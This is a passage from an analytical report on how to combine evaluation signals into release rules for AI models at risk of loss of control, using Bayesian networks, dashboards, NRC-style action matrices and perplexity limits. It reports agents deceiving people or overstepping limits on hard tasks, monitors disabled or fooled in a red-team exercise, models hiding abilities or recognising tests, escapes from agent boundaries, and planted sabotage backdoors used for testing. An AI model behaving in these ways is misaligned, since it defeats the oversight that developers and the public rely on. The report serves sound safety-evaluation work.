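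The team combines the steps with AND (all are needed) and OR (any one is enough). Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker can get in by tricking an employee (30%) or by exploiting a software flaw (20%), and must then run malicious code (50%). The chance of getting in is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 44%, and the chance of both getting in and running the code is 0.44 × 0.5 = 22%. A computer repeats the calculation many times with values drawn from the experts' ranges, so that the result reflects their uncertainty. The result is an estimate such as "a 10% chance of more than $1 billion in damage a year", which a regulator could compare with a limit.

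Asking experts is slow, since a single scenario can take up to a month of their part-time work. In the companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), nine experts worked through one scenario, and language models playing experts supplied estimates for the others. This saves time, but it relies on AI systems to judge the danger of AI systems, possibly with the same blind spots. In a small test of human judgment, Murray and colleagues secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to an expert reviewer, who objected to all three. The reviewer could spot implausible numbers, but this doesn't show that the other nine probabilities were right.

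Murray and colleagues believe the method would also work for loss of control, but they have tested it in depth only on hacking. For loss of control, there is no history of attacks without AI to use as a baseline, and the team has since leaned towards a more qualitative approach.

### Where the numbers come from

Both proposals need many numbers that nobody has measured. In September 2026, Jackson and colleagues described the main difficulties, drawing on a workshop with 22 experts. One is that the number of pairwise correlations grows faster than the number of parameters. Five parameters have ten correlations, and ten parameters have forty-five. Most current models assume that the parameters are independent, which Jackson and colleagues call "rarely justified". For example, an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at evading detection. If two steps each have a 10%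 chance of success, multiplying gives a 1% chance that both succeed, but if one ability decides both, the true figure is 10%.

Modelling the dependence between signals adds another number to guess for each correlation. The probability tables also grow with the number of causes. A yes-or-no node with three yes-or-no causes needs eight probabilities, and one with ten needs 1,024. Murray and colleagues give shared causes their own node where they can identify them, but they left out the chance that testers failed to bring out what a system can do, perhaps because it hid its abilities. They expect this to matter more than any other parameter, and such a failure would make every estimate too low at once.

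Scarce data make even a single likelihood ratio uncertain. Suppose an alarm detects 80% of dangerous systems and has not fired on any of 30 safe ones. Its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 9.5%, so the developer can say with 95% confidence only that an alarm multiplies the odds that a system is dangerous by at least 8. The detection rate is harder to establish than the false-alarm rate, and the starting probability is harder still, because there is no record of past losses of control from which to estimate it.

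Defenders of probability models answer that fixed rules depend on the same assumptions but leave them unstated. A two-of-three rule treats the alarms as equally informative, and a developer who takes three alarms as near-proof of danger assumes that the alarms err independently. Jackson and colleagues argue that people who build a network have to spell out what would have to be true for a disaster to happen, even if the network has little predictive power. Wisakanto and colleagues object that existing assessments often leave critical assumptions undocumented, so nobody can check how far a claim of safety extends.

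The reply is persuasive about assumptions, and it also suggests that a developer with poor numbers can vary them and see whether the decision changes. If two of the three alarms fire, the probability of danger is 12.6% when 1% of systems are dangerous and 78.0% when 20% are. Both are above 4.8%, the threshold for acting when a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, so the developer should act at either starting figure. If only one alarm fires, the probability runs from 0.4% to 9.0% over the same range, so the decision depends on the starting figure.

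A developer who wants to release a system can manipulate a probability model by adjusting a few of its forty uncertain inputs until the result falls below the threshold. An outsider would find this harder to notice than a broken two-of-three rule. The developer should therefore fix the network, its probability tables and the threshold before seeing the results. The workshop paper predicts that thresholds fixed in advance will need simpler, more repeatable models than exploratory work does, and argues that outside evaluators should be able to challenge them.

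A scenario model also covers only the scenarios that somebody thought of. Workshop participants warned that many current estimates are in effect lower bounds on the total risk. A high estimate can justify a halt, but a low one can't show that a system is safe. The participants preferred several models with different assumptions to a single large one. Two models may disagree widely about the damage and still rank the same safeguard first, which is enough to decide which safeguard to build next but not whether to release the system.

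## Dashboards and the people who read them

A dashboard shows the surrogates side by side and leaves the reader to weigh them. Models A and C in the running example have similar averages, but their separate readings show that A's supervision has to stay good and that C needs a better monitor. A dashboard also avoids false precision. The small Bayesian network gave a 1.8% probability of an incident, which looks exact although every input was a guess.

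The main objection to dashboards is that release is a single decision, so whoever makes it still has to combine the readings in their head. Nobody else can check the weights they use, which may change from one model to the next or as a release date approaches. An average can hide a dangerous value, but anyone with the formula can find out when it does. Ignoring the oversight reading on a dashboard hides a dangerous value just as thoroughly and leaves no record. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that safety standards cannot develop while everyone has to rely on opaque judgement, and that AI companies rarely make standardised claims about risk that an outsider could disprove.

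### METR's verdict without a formula

METR's report on AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, published in May 2026, is close to a dashboard for loss of control. METR set out six key facts under means, motive and opportunity. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the findings, which point both ways under each heading:

| | Worrying | Reassuring |
|---|---|---|
| Means | Agents finish software projects that would take experts days or weeks, if progress is cheap to check | They are much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent |
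| Motive | On hard tasks, they routinely deceive people or overstep limits in order to finish, or to seem to | METR knows of no agent that took egregious steps to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios |
| Opportunity | Monitors vary in quality, and a skilled person can disable or fool them | Models need written reasoning for hard tasks, which monitors can read, and real monitors caught many cases |

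METR concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one going if the company made a determined effort to shut it down. METR used no formula to reach this conclusion and gave no probability for "plausibly".

Relying on judgement let METR give little weight to evidence it distrusted, such as propensity benchmarks and staged demonstrations of misalignment, and take some notable absences of evidence into account. It also let METR explain how one finding depended on another. A METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving AI, and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. If the monitors had also read the researcher's notes, they would have caught the attempt almost immediately. An AI's written reasoning is equivalent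 to those notes, so the reassuring finding about opportunity holds only while models reason in words that monitors can read and trust. GPT-6 Astra's greater control over its written reasoning makes that condition less secure, and people who saw only a single score for opportunity would not have known to watch for it.

A dashboard can still hide information, because someone decides what goes on it. The four companies could redact their non-public information, and could withdraw silently until they approved its use. METR says it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and that it tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

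### Anthropic's chain of claims

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) supports its misalignment rating with eight claims, most of them stated as verbal probabilities. Three of these are that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that undiscovered severe misalignment across all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely, and that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment exists. The others cover misalignment known to Anthropic, misalignment that appears only in certain situations, deliberately engineered misalignment, and whether the company has considered enough threats.

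The overall rating rose from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a summary for security specialists. Anthropic thought the evidence could still plausibly support "very low".

When a dashboard gives probabilities in words, readers have to choose the numbers and combine them themselves. Suppose it describes hidden misalignment as "very unlikely" and safeguards as "somewhat likely" to contain it. A reader who takes these phrases to mean 5% and 60% puts the chance of uncontained hidden misalignment at 0.05 × 0.4 = 2%. A reader who takes them to mean 1% and 75% gets 0.01 × 0.25 = 0.25%. The estimates differ by a factor of eight, yet both readers might call the result "low".

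Anthropic bases its claim that hidden, pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" on four pieces of evidence. It rates such misalignment as unlikely given its experience with earlier models, somewhat unlikely given experiments with adversarially designed training, somewhat unlikely given how it trained these particular models, and unlikely given its tests of their alignment. The combined claim is stronger than any of the four. This is sound if the four could be wrong independently, but if models behave well because they recognise tests, the first and last could both be falsely reassuring. Anthropic lists test awareness among the report's limitations. Stating the four claims separately at least lets a critic find the weak point.

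A one-word rating can also hide a change from people who see only the rating. The rating for the risk from AI that automates AI research stayed at "low", but ai.rud.is notes that Anthropic was less sure of it than before, partly because its best tests had become too easy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. These two findings are compatible, because an early warning is supposed to come while the risk is still low.

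### When a verdict has one support

METR reviewed the misalignment rating in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) also settled on "low" as their best guess, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less credit to safeguards or alignment training, and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After reading material missing from the public version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose. Their review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

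A verdict that depends on a single reason can change quickly. In the invented example below, a catastrophe requires a capable enough model, bad motives and failed safeguards. Each percentage is the probability of one condition given the ones before it, so their product is the probability that all three hold.

| | Capable enough | Bad motives | Safeguards fail | All three | All three, once "capable enough" reaches 80% |
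|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer X | 2% | 30% | 50% | 0.3% | 12% |
| Developer Y | 15% | 15% | 15% | 0.3% | 1.8% |

Both developers start with the same low risk. When new models make the first condition likely, X's risk rises fortyfold and Y's about fivefold. Neither a composite score nor a rating of "low" would show a difference between them until it was too late to prepare. A dashboard would show that X's low risk depends almost entirely on its models being too weak to do much harm.

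A "low" rating like X's should therefore lapse once capability passes a stated level, and the developer should then have to justify a new rating with evidence about motives or safeguards. That level has to be set well below the point of danger, because better safeguards take time to build. METR had already predicted in May that robust rogue deployments would become substantially more plausible within months. When its October review appeared, the models Anthropic had rated were at least three months old.

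### Experts against formulas

Psychologists have long compared experts who weigh evidence in their heads with formulas that combine it mechanically. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies of predictions about health and behaviour, such as diagnoses and students' grades. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average, even when the experts had more experience. Depending on the analysis, the formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and the experts did substantially better in 6% to 16%.

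In *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues (2013) found a larger difference between formulas and expert judgement. Combining information about job applicants with a formula gave a correlation of 0.44 with later job performance, compared with 0.28 when experts combined it by judgement, even though many of the experts knew the job and the organisation well.

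These results don't carry over directly to loss of control. Many of the formulas used weights derived from past outcomes, and loss of control has none. Robyn Dawes (1979) showed in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* that formulas with equal weights also tended to beat experts, which makes this less of a problem. But Dawes could check those formulas against real outcomes, and he knew whether a higher score on each measure should raise or lower the prediction. For AI, people can disagree even about that, for example about whether a model asking many clarifying questions is a sign of more or less risk.

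Experts also have an advantage when something happens that the formula leaves out. In the psychologist Paul Meehl's classic example, a formula predicts that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but an observer knows that the professor has just broken a leg. AI changes so fast that such surprises may be common, and METR's point about readable reasoning is arguably an example. But if experts were good at telling real exceptions from imagined ones, they should have outperformed formulas more often in the studies that Grove and colleagues pooled.

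The advantage of a formula that carries over best is its consistency, because it gives the same result for the same readings, whoever uses it and however much a delay would cost. A developer judging its own model has a much larger stake in the result than most of the experts in these studies probably had. The evidence therefore favours having experts choose the surrogates and check each reading, then using a rule fixed in advance to decide at least the minimum action. Developers could also test their experts where outcomes are available. For example, they could give experts the separate scores for the 13 models that Huang and colleagues studied, ask them to rank the models, and compare that ranking with the models' simulated failures.

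### Measures that only one system has

People who read a dashboard don't use everything on it. In *The Balanced Scorecard*, Lipe and Salterio (2000) asked 58 business students to play a senior executive at a clothing company and rate the managers of two divisions. Each division's scorecard had 16 measures, eight common to both divisions and eight unique to that division's strategy. The researchers varied which manager did better on each kind. The common measures affected the students' ratings, and the unique ones had no detectable effect.

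A likely reason is that measures shared by both managers are easier to compare. The finding is about what people pay attention to rather than how accurate they are, so the lack of outcome data for loss of control matters less here than it does for the prediction studies. However, the students had no real responsibility for the company, and they were rating two managers together. Someone deciding whether to release a single AI model has less reason to look for measures that it shares with other models.

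Still, safety staff usually compare a new model with its predecessor, and the first sign of a new danger may well come from a test that the predecessor never took. Suppose a new model matches the old one on twelve shared benchmarks but tampers with its own monitor in a new test. A reader who behaved like the students would call the two models equally safe. One precaution is to require a written judgement on each unshared result before anyone compares the models.

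### What users of a safety index understood

The EuroSafeAI index, which lets readers switch between average and worst-case scores, comes with some evidence about its readers. Emmerson and colleagues had 21 people explore the dashboard freely and then rate 13 statements from 1 to 5. The table shows how many gave a 4 or 5 on some of the topics:

| Topic of the statement | Ratings of 4 or 5, out of 21 |
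|---|---|
| What the score means | 20 |
| Which direction is safer | 20 |
| Whether the display shows an average or a worst case | 17 |
| Where to find the sources, methods and limitations | 15 |
| How to treat missing evidence | 12 |
| Whether a total is enough to call an organisation safe | 12 |
| What the score does not represent | 10 |

Twice as many users felt sure of what the score means as felt sure of what it leaves out. This matters for the loss-of-control score, which comes only from models' own statements. Someone who understands that 75 is better than 65 might still believe that a model that scores 75 would be easy to shut down.

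The survey probably overstates how well people understood the index. Emmerson and colleagues used a convenience sample, and they asked people whether they understood the index but didn't test their understanding or have them make a decision. A harder test would be to give readers a dashboard with a known gap, such as a missing oversight result, and count how many notice it before recommending a release.

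### A dashboard with required responses

The NRC uses a dashboard whose readers have less freedom. Its Action Matrix, set out in NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (2026), takes two kinds of input for each US reactor: performance indicators, such as the index of emergency equipment, and the findings of inspectors. Each input gets a colour for its importance to safety, which is green for very low, white for low, yellow for moderate or red for high. The colours place the plant in one of five columns, and the column determines how the NRC responds:

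| Column | What puts a plant there | Main response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Everything green, apart from any white findings that the plant identified itself | Routine inspection |
| 2 | One or more other white inputs | The plant analyses the causes, and the NRC carries out an extra inspection |
| 3 | One yellow input | A broader inspection, and a check on whether the plant's safety culture contributed |
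| 4 | Two or more yellow inputs, or one red | A much deeper inspection, an outside assessment of safety culture, an improvement plan and normally a meeting with the NRC's commissioners |
| 5 | The NRC no longer has reasonable assurance that the plant can or will operate safely | An order to shut down |

The matrix doesn't average the colours, so green inputs can't make up for a red one. A single red input is enough to trigger a response, and so are two yellow ones. Everyone can still see which inputs triggered the response, so inspectors know where to start.

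The NRC uses judgement to decide whether to place a plant in Column 5, the most drastic step. It gives examples of reasons to do so, such as repeated serious violations, but no colour leads there automatically. In Column 4, the NRC must at least put the plant's commitments in a formal letter, and it may take stronger measures, including ordering a shutdown.

The NRC can also do less than the matrix requires. To do so, a regional office must write down what the matrix calls for, what it wants to do instead and why. The agency's top staff official must approve the request and tell the commissioners, and the NRC publishes the memo. The deviation changes the NRC's response, but the plant stays in the same column of the matrix. Staff then look into why the deviation was necessary and whether the guidance should change. This process lets experts act on a decisive fact that the matrix leaves out,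 and it creates a record of how often they claimed to know one.

An AI developer could colour its surrogates the same way. With invented thresholds of 0.4 for white, 0.6 for yellow and 0.85 for red, Models A and C would each have one red reading and go to Column 4. Model B would have three white readings and go to Column 2, and Model D would stay in Column 1. Model A's red reading is for capability, which better supervision does not lower, so the developer would need another way to move it out of Column 4. The developer could adapt the NRC's rule that a plant leaves only after it has carried out the actions listed in its letter, which for Model A could be safeguards.

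### Several small faults

Until May 2026, three white inputs in one area of performance also put a plant in Column 3, so a pattern of small faults could lead to the same response as one larger fault. NRC's *Recommendations for Revising the Reactor Oversight Process* (2025) proposed ending this. The staff argued that each white input should get a response proportionate to its own low risk, and that no plant had reached Column 3 this way since 2015. They acknowledged that a plant in decline might then stay in Column 2 for too long. The Commission approved the change in January 2026, in NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026).

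Commissioner Crowell drew the opposite conclusion from the same record, suggesting in *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-25-0045* that plants might have stayed below three white inputs because the rule was working. Ten years without a case can't show which view is right, since an effective deterrent and an unnecessary rule would both produce that result. Developers will have the same difficulty with any loss-of-control trigger that never fires.

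The change matters most when small faults have a common cause, such as poor management. Each fault may pose little risk, but the cause can later produce worse ones. Some protection remains, because a plant with several white inputs in one area still has to analyse them together. If Model B's three white readings counted as one area, the old rule would have put it in Column 3, but the new rule would keep it in Column 2 however many white readings it had.

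The Commission also decided that white findings no longer count towards a plant's column if the plant identified them itself, although inspectors still check the repairs. Crowell supported this change. The exemption rewards plants for looking for problems, and AI developers need a similar incentive, because a developer that searches hard for misbehaviour will otherwise look worse than one that doesn't. The NRC's staff warned that the exemption could mask declining performance and lead to arguments over who found a fault first. They estimated that plants had identified about 20% of white findings over the previous decade.

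In March 2026 the NRC voted to scale back its routine inspections. Together with other changes, some still only proposed, this would cut inspection hours by 38%, according to *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). The agency cites the industry's improved performance. But inspection findings supply many of the colours in the matrix, so fewer hours could make some plants look greener without making them safer. An AI dashboard would have the same weakness if a developer cut its testing, so it should show the number of tests alongside the results.

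## Building a layered rule and testing it before use

A developer can use several ways of combining surrogates in the same procedure, because each can do a different job. A veto responds to one extreme reading, and a count responds to several moderate ones. A composite score is better reserved for tracking trends across models, and a dashboard lets reviewers see the readings behind any result.

### Four layers

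With invented thresholds, the procedure could look like this:

| Layer | Condition | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Veto | Any family of surrogates reads 0.8 or more | A fixed action that depends on the family |
| Count | At least two families read 0.4 or more | No release until a written review |
| Composite score | The average rises from one model to the next | More frequent tests and a fresh look at the thresholds, but no action on a single model |
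| Dashboard | Always on display | Reviewers may order more than the other layers require |

The rule counts families rather than individual tests, so several tests with a common cause count only once. Each veto has its own remedy. A capability reading of 0.8 requires an oversight failure of 0.1 or less, as in the if-then pairs described earlier. A propensity reading of 0.8 stops all use outside testing until someone finds the cause. An oversight failure of 0.8 means a person must approve every action the model takes until the monitor improves.

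The first two layers can be checked against the counting rules. Take the three independent alarms and bell curves from the earlier example, and give each alarm a second, higher threshold that only 1% of safe systems pass. On those curves, 42% of dangerous systems pass it. Per 1,000 systems, of which 50 are dangerous, the results are:

| Act if | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Dangerous systems missed | False alarms |
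|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least two pass the lower threshold | 89.6% | 2.8% | 5.2 | 26.6 |
| Any passes the higher threshold, or at least two pass the lower | 94.6% | 5.2% | 2.7 | 49.7 |
| Any passes the lower threshold | 99.2% | 27.1% | 0.4 | 257.45 |

The layered rule is the best of the three if a miss is between about 9 and 91 times as bad as a false alarm. It does well because it distinguishes a lone reading barely over the threshold from one far past it.

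The Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite of many benchmarks, shows how the third layer can be useful. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score grew almost twice as fast over the latest two years as over the two years before. If a developer needs six months to build a safeguard and sets an early warning six months ahead of the danger, a doubling in the speed of progress would leave only about three months to build it.

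The index uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability together. According to the summary *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, it can therefore score a model from any subset of the benchmarks. This is useful for tracking a trend, because one missing result doesn't interrupt the series, but it would be dangerous in a veto, because a model that skipped every hacking test would still get a respectable score.

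### Every rule on the four models

The table applies the main rules to Models A to D. For the Bayesian network, a reading of 0.4 or more counts as an alarm, and a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm.

| Rule | Models flagged |
|---|---|
| All at least 0.4 | B |
| At least two at 0.4 or more | B |
| Average at least 0.45 | B |
| Product at least 0.1 | B |
| Bayesian network | B |
| Bayesian network that allows for test recognition | A, B |
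| If-then pairs for capability and oversight | A, B |
| Any at least 0.8 | A, C |
| Any at least 0.8, or two at least 0.4 | A, B, C |

Five of the nine rules flag only Model B, which is middling on everything. Their agreement is weak evidence that B is the most dangerous, because with these thresholds all five need more than one high reading to flag a model. Only the two rules with a veto flag Model C, whose misbehaviour hardly anyone would notice.

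Whether flagging Model A is a false alarm depends on what the flag leads to. A halt would be hard to defend if A's low readings for propensity and oversight failure are right, but the layered rule doesn't halt A. It requires the developer to reduce A's oversight failure from 0.2 to 0.1, which means halving the share of misbehaviour that gets past the monitor.

That requirement protects against a mistake in the propensity reading. If A's true propensity were 0.5 instead of 0.1, its product would be 0.09, and the better monitor would cut it to 0.045. Once nearly every new model passes the capability threshold, the flag will do little to identify unusual models, but developers will still have to supervise the flagged models well.

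### What a missing reading counts as

If nobody measures Model C's oversight, the average of its two remaining readings is 0.2, which makes C look safer than Model D. Counting the missing reading as a moderate 0.4 would let C pass the rule, because only one family would be past the lower threshold. A family with no valid reading should therefore count as extreme, and the required action should be to get the reading. This can delay a safe model, but it means a developer gains nothing by skipping a test it expects the model to fail. Readings should also expire when the model, its tools or its monitor changes.

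Gaps will be common. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) audited 102 safety evaluations of AI agents published between January 2025 and September 2026. Of these, 87 recorded whether the agent overstepped its limits or broke its instructions, and 26 treated stopping safely as a separate outcome, but only 20 did both. Seventy-nine counted running out of attempts as an ordinary failure, and none reported everything needed to work out how the risk builds up as an agent keeps trying.

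That build-up can move a reading across a threshold. If an agent has a constant chance *e* of escaping its limits on each attempt, and a chance *r* of ending safely by finishing or giving up, Bouke's model gives the chance of an escape within *K* attempts as:

*e* / (*e* + *r*) × [1 − (1 − *e* − *r*)^*K*]

With *e* at 1% and no safe endings, the result is 9.6% for 10 attempts and 63% for 100. A test that cut the agent off after 10 attempts would therefore understate the risk for a product that allows 100. If the agent also had a 4% chance of ending safely on each attempt, the figure for 100 attempts would be only 20%, so it matters to record safe endings separately. If a product allows more attempts than the test did, the reading should count as missing until someone recalculates it or reruns the test.

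An escape also requires both an agent that tries and a boundary that fails. If an agent oversteps on 20% of its attempts and the boundary blocks 99% of those oversteps, only 0.2% of attempts result in an overstep that takes effect. A log that records only effects would make the agent look well behaved, so the propensity reading should include blocked oversteps. In 20 of the 22 real incidents that Bouke examined, the environment did not stop the forbidden action from taking effect. If an agent can hide its actions, its log will show too few oversteps, so a clean log from a weak monitor is closer to a missing reading than to a zero.

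### Who may override the result

Anyone on the safety staff should be able to override the rule by ordering more than it requires, since the harm from a mistake is usually a delay. An override to do less should need approval from a named senior person who isn't responsible for the product's launch date.

Campos and colleagues describe a structure that could handle this. Each risk has an owner, the company's board oversees how senior managers decide about risk, and an independent audit function can challenge them. The risk owner could request an override, a board committee could decide on it, and the auditors could later check whether the reasons proved sound.

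The record of each override can follow the nuclear regulator's deviation memos, with the surrogate readings added. It also needs to give the exception an expiry date, or an exception made for one model will become the policy for its successors by default. If a developer overrides half of its triggers, either the thresholds are wrong or nobody takes the rule seriously, and the written reasons should help to show which.

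### Stepwise rules against scores

A layered rule discards information, because once a veto applies, the other readings no longer affect the minimum action. Research on failing banks suggests that the loss can be small, though a statistician might expect a formula that weighs every reading to do better.

Aikman, Galesic and colleagues (2021), in *Taking uncertainty seriously*, studied large banks from several countries in the global financial crisis. They compared regressions, which weight and add up many indicators, with "fast-and-frugal" decision trees, which are sequences of questions where any answer can end the process. For example, the first question might be whether a bank has too little capital for its size. If it does, the bank is flagged at once. If not, the next question is how much the bank lends compared with its deposits. The trees performed about as well as the regressions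 while using less information. Among single indicators, simple ones such as the ratio of capital to assets often predicted failures better than more complex ones.

The explanation lies in how prediction errors arise:

prediction error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is the error that remains on average because a method is too simple to fit the truth. Variance is the error that comes from fitting the method to one sample, and noise is the error that no method can remove. A simple rule has more bias but less variance, because it has fewer numbers to estimate.

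In an invented example, a simple rule has a bias of 0.1 and a variance of 0.002, so its error before noise (squared bias plus variance) is 0.012. A complex model has a bias of 0.02 and a variance of 0.4 divided by the number of past cases. With 1,000 cases, the complex model's error is 0.0008, far lower than the simple rule's. With 13 cases, the number of models that Huang and colleagues tested, its error is 0.031, more than twice the simple rule's. The two errors are equal at about 34 cases.

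There are no past cases of loss of control, which favours simple rules but also leaves no way to find a good one. Aikman and colleagues could check their trees against banks that failed. Their result is evidence that a short tree can match a regression, but it doesn't show that a tree with guessed thresholds would work. They recommend using simple approaches alongside complex ones, not in place of them. SUERF's policy brief *Regulatory complexity uncertainty and systemic risk* adds that complicated regulation itself creates uncertainty, because nobody knows how banks will react to so many constraints at once.

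Software security has had a similar dispute over the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates the severity of a software flaw from 0 to 10. In version 3.1, its formula turns ordered labels such as "low" and "high" into numbers, then multiplies and adds them. In 2019 researchers at Carnegie Mellon University proposed a decision tree instead, the Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC). They objected that the CVSS formula had no clear justification and that people can't tell from a severity score what to do. In the later version of their tree for organisations that install patches, the decision depends on whether attackers already use the flaw, how exposed the system is, whether an attack can be automated and how much harm it would do. The result is one of four actions, from deferring the patch to installing it immediately.

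Defenders of CVSS reply that its basic score measures severity and was never meant to measure risk by itself. Version 4.0, which the maintaining organisation, FIRST, released in 2023, also replaced the old formula with scores based on experts' comparisons of groups of flaws. The tree has drawbacks too. Its questions have three, three, two and four possible answers, which makes 72 combinations, and somebody had to choose an action for each. With only four actions, it also can't rank a thousand flaws that all need a patch "soon".

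SSVC lets people argue about one branch at a time. Someone who thinks a flaw under active attack always deserves an immediate patch can find the branches that lead to a different decision. With a score, they would have to work out which weights to change and what else those changes would affect. The case for SSVC is mostly this kind of reasoning about decisions, so it is weaker evidence than the bank failures.

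### Changing the weights and removing a surrogate

The easiest test is to change the numbers and see whether the verdict changes. In the running example, the equal-weight average flags only Model B. Raising capability's weight to 60%, with 20% for each of the others, flags Models A and B, while giving oversight failure 60% flags Models B and C. Only the verdicts on B and D are the same under all three sets of weights. The layered rule has no weights, and its result is the same for any lower threshold above 0.3 and up to 0.5, and any veto threshold above 0.3 and up to 0.9.

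If each reading varied between repeated tests with a standard deviation of 0.05, Model C's average would reach 0.45 in about 28% of repeats, so a verdict based on the average would depend heavily on chance. Under the layered rule, C would pass the veto in only about 2% of repeats.

Another test removes one surrogate at a time and recalculates each rule from the other two, without treating the gap as a missing reading:

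| Surrogate removed | Layered rule flags | Average flags |
|---|---|---|
| None | A, B, C | B |
| Capability | B, C | B, C |
| Propensity | A, B, C | A, B, C |
| Oversight failure | A, B | A, B |

The two rules give the same results when any one surrogate is removed. The average misses A and C only when all three surrogates are present, because the additional low reading is enough to mask the high one.

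Removing propensity from the layered rule changes none of the results in the table, but only because none of the four models has a high propensity. A fifth invented model with readings of 0.3, 0.9 and 0.3 would be flagged for its propensity alone. A set of test cases therefore needs, for each trigger, at least one case that only that trigger would flag.

### Replaying the past and planting faults

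A replay applies the finished rule to past models, using only what the developer knew at the time. It shows how often the rule would have fired and what it would have delayed. The developer should set the thresholds on one group of models and replay the rule on later ones, because a rule will look good on the cases used to tune it. If a rule fires on 3 of 20 past models, the 95% confidence interval for its firing rate runs from 3% to 38%, and it should be wider if many of the 20 are versions of the same model.

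No past model has caused a strict loss of control, so replaying the rule on past models gives a good deal of evidence about false alarms but almost none about detection. Testing detection requires planted faults. A developer can train a model to sabotage its work when a certain phrase appears, teach another to hide an ability, weaken a monitor on purpose or delete a result from the dashboard. The people who run the procedure shouldn't know which cases are planted. The test should count a planted fault as caught only if they take the required action, because an alarm that somebody explains away is as much a failure as one that never fires.

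If the rule catches all of 20 independent planted faults, the developer can be 95% confident only that it catches at least 86% of faults like those. Some faults should affect two families at once, because those are most likely to defeat a rule that relies on a count. Others should come from people who work without a list. Campos and colleagues recommend open-ended testing for hazards that the risk model left out. For example, a model that can read very long documents can become dangerous through what it reads during use rather than what it learned in training.

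### A proposed limit on perplexity

A rule that passes these tests can still fail once developers have a reason to get around it. A public argument about perplexity in late 2026 shows how. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower figure means better prediction. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, also called the loss, and measure it after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text.

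In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued for using perplexity to compare developers and inform shared safety standards. He published OpenAI's own figures, although they help its competitors. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the proposal, under which developers would agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements". They would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a stated milestone. This is an if-then pair, with perplexity as the capability metric and the milestone as the control. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a week later, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for labs to agree on limits, with safeguards required before each step up.

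Anthropic's chief science officer replied on December 4. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the data and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but saw three drawbacks in loss as the basis for a limit. The first concerns reinforcement learning, the later stage that trains a model by rewarding good results. Loss after pretraining doesn't register it. Kaplan in effect replayed the limit on OpenAI's past models, using Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the figures:

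| Model | Loss (lower is better) | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, which is more capable. This mismatch between loss and capability can last for years. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that OpenAI's perplexity graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later, though a change in how the models split text may distort the comparison.

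Ivanov measured the same effect in models that anyone can download (*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*). Among reasoning models with the same perplexity, the capability index rose 52% as fast as it did for the best such models overall (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). If that carried over to the leading labs, which Ivanov calls far from given, capping perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress.

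Rules based on the size of a training run have the same weakness. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that regulators could once track progress through the scarce chips and energy that pretraining needed, because scale was the main source of new capability. According to Faisal, Anthropic has disclosed that it trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, far fewer than outsiders had assumed.

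### Ways to cheat, and ways to comply without slowing down

Kaplan's second objection is that a lab can easily make its loss look worse without weakening the model, as 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that could never write the letter Z. It might be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it would give zero probability to any text with a Z. An auditor would notice that trick, but subtler ones would be harder to spot, and it may be unclear whether an unusual training method counts as cheating.

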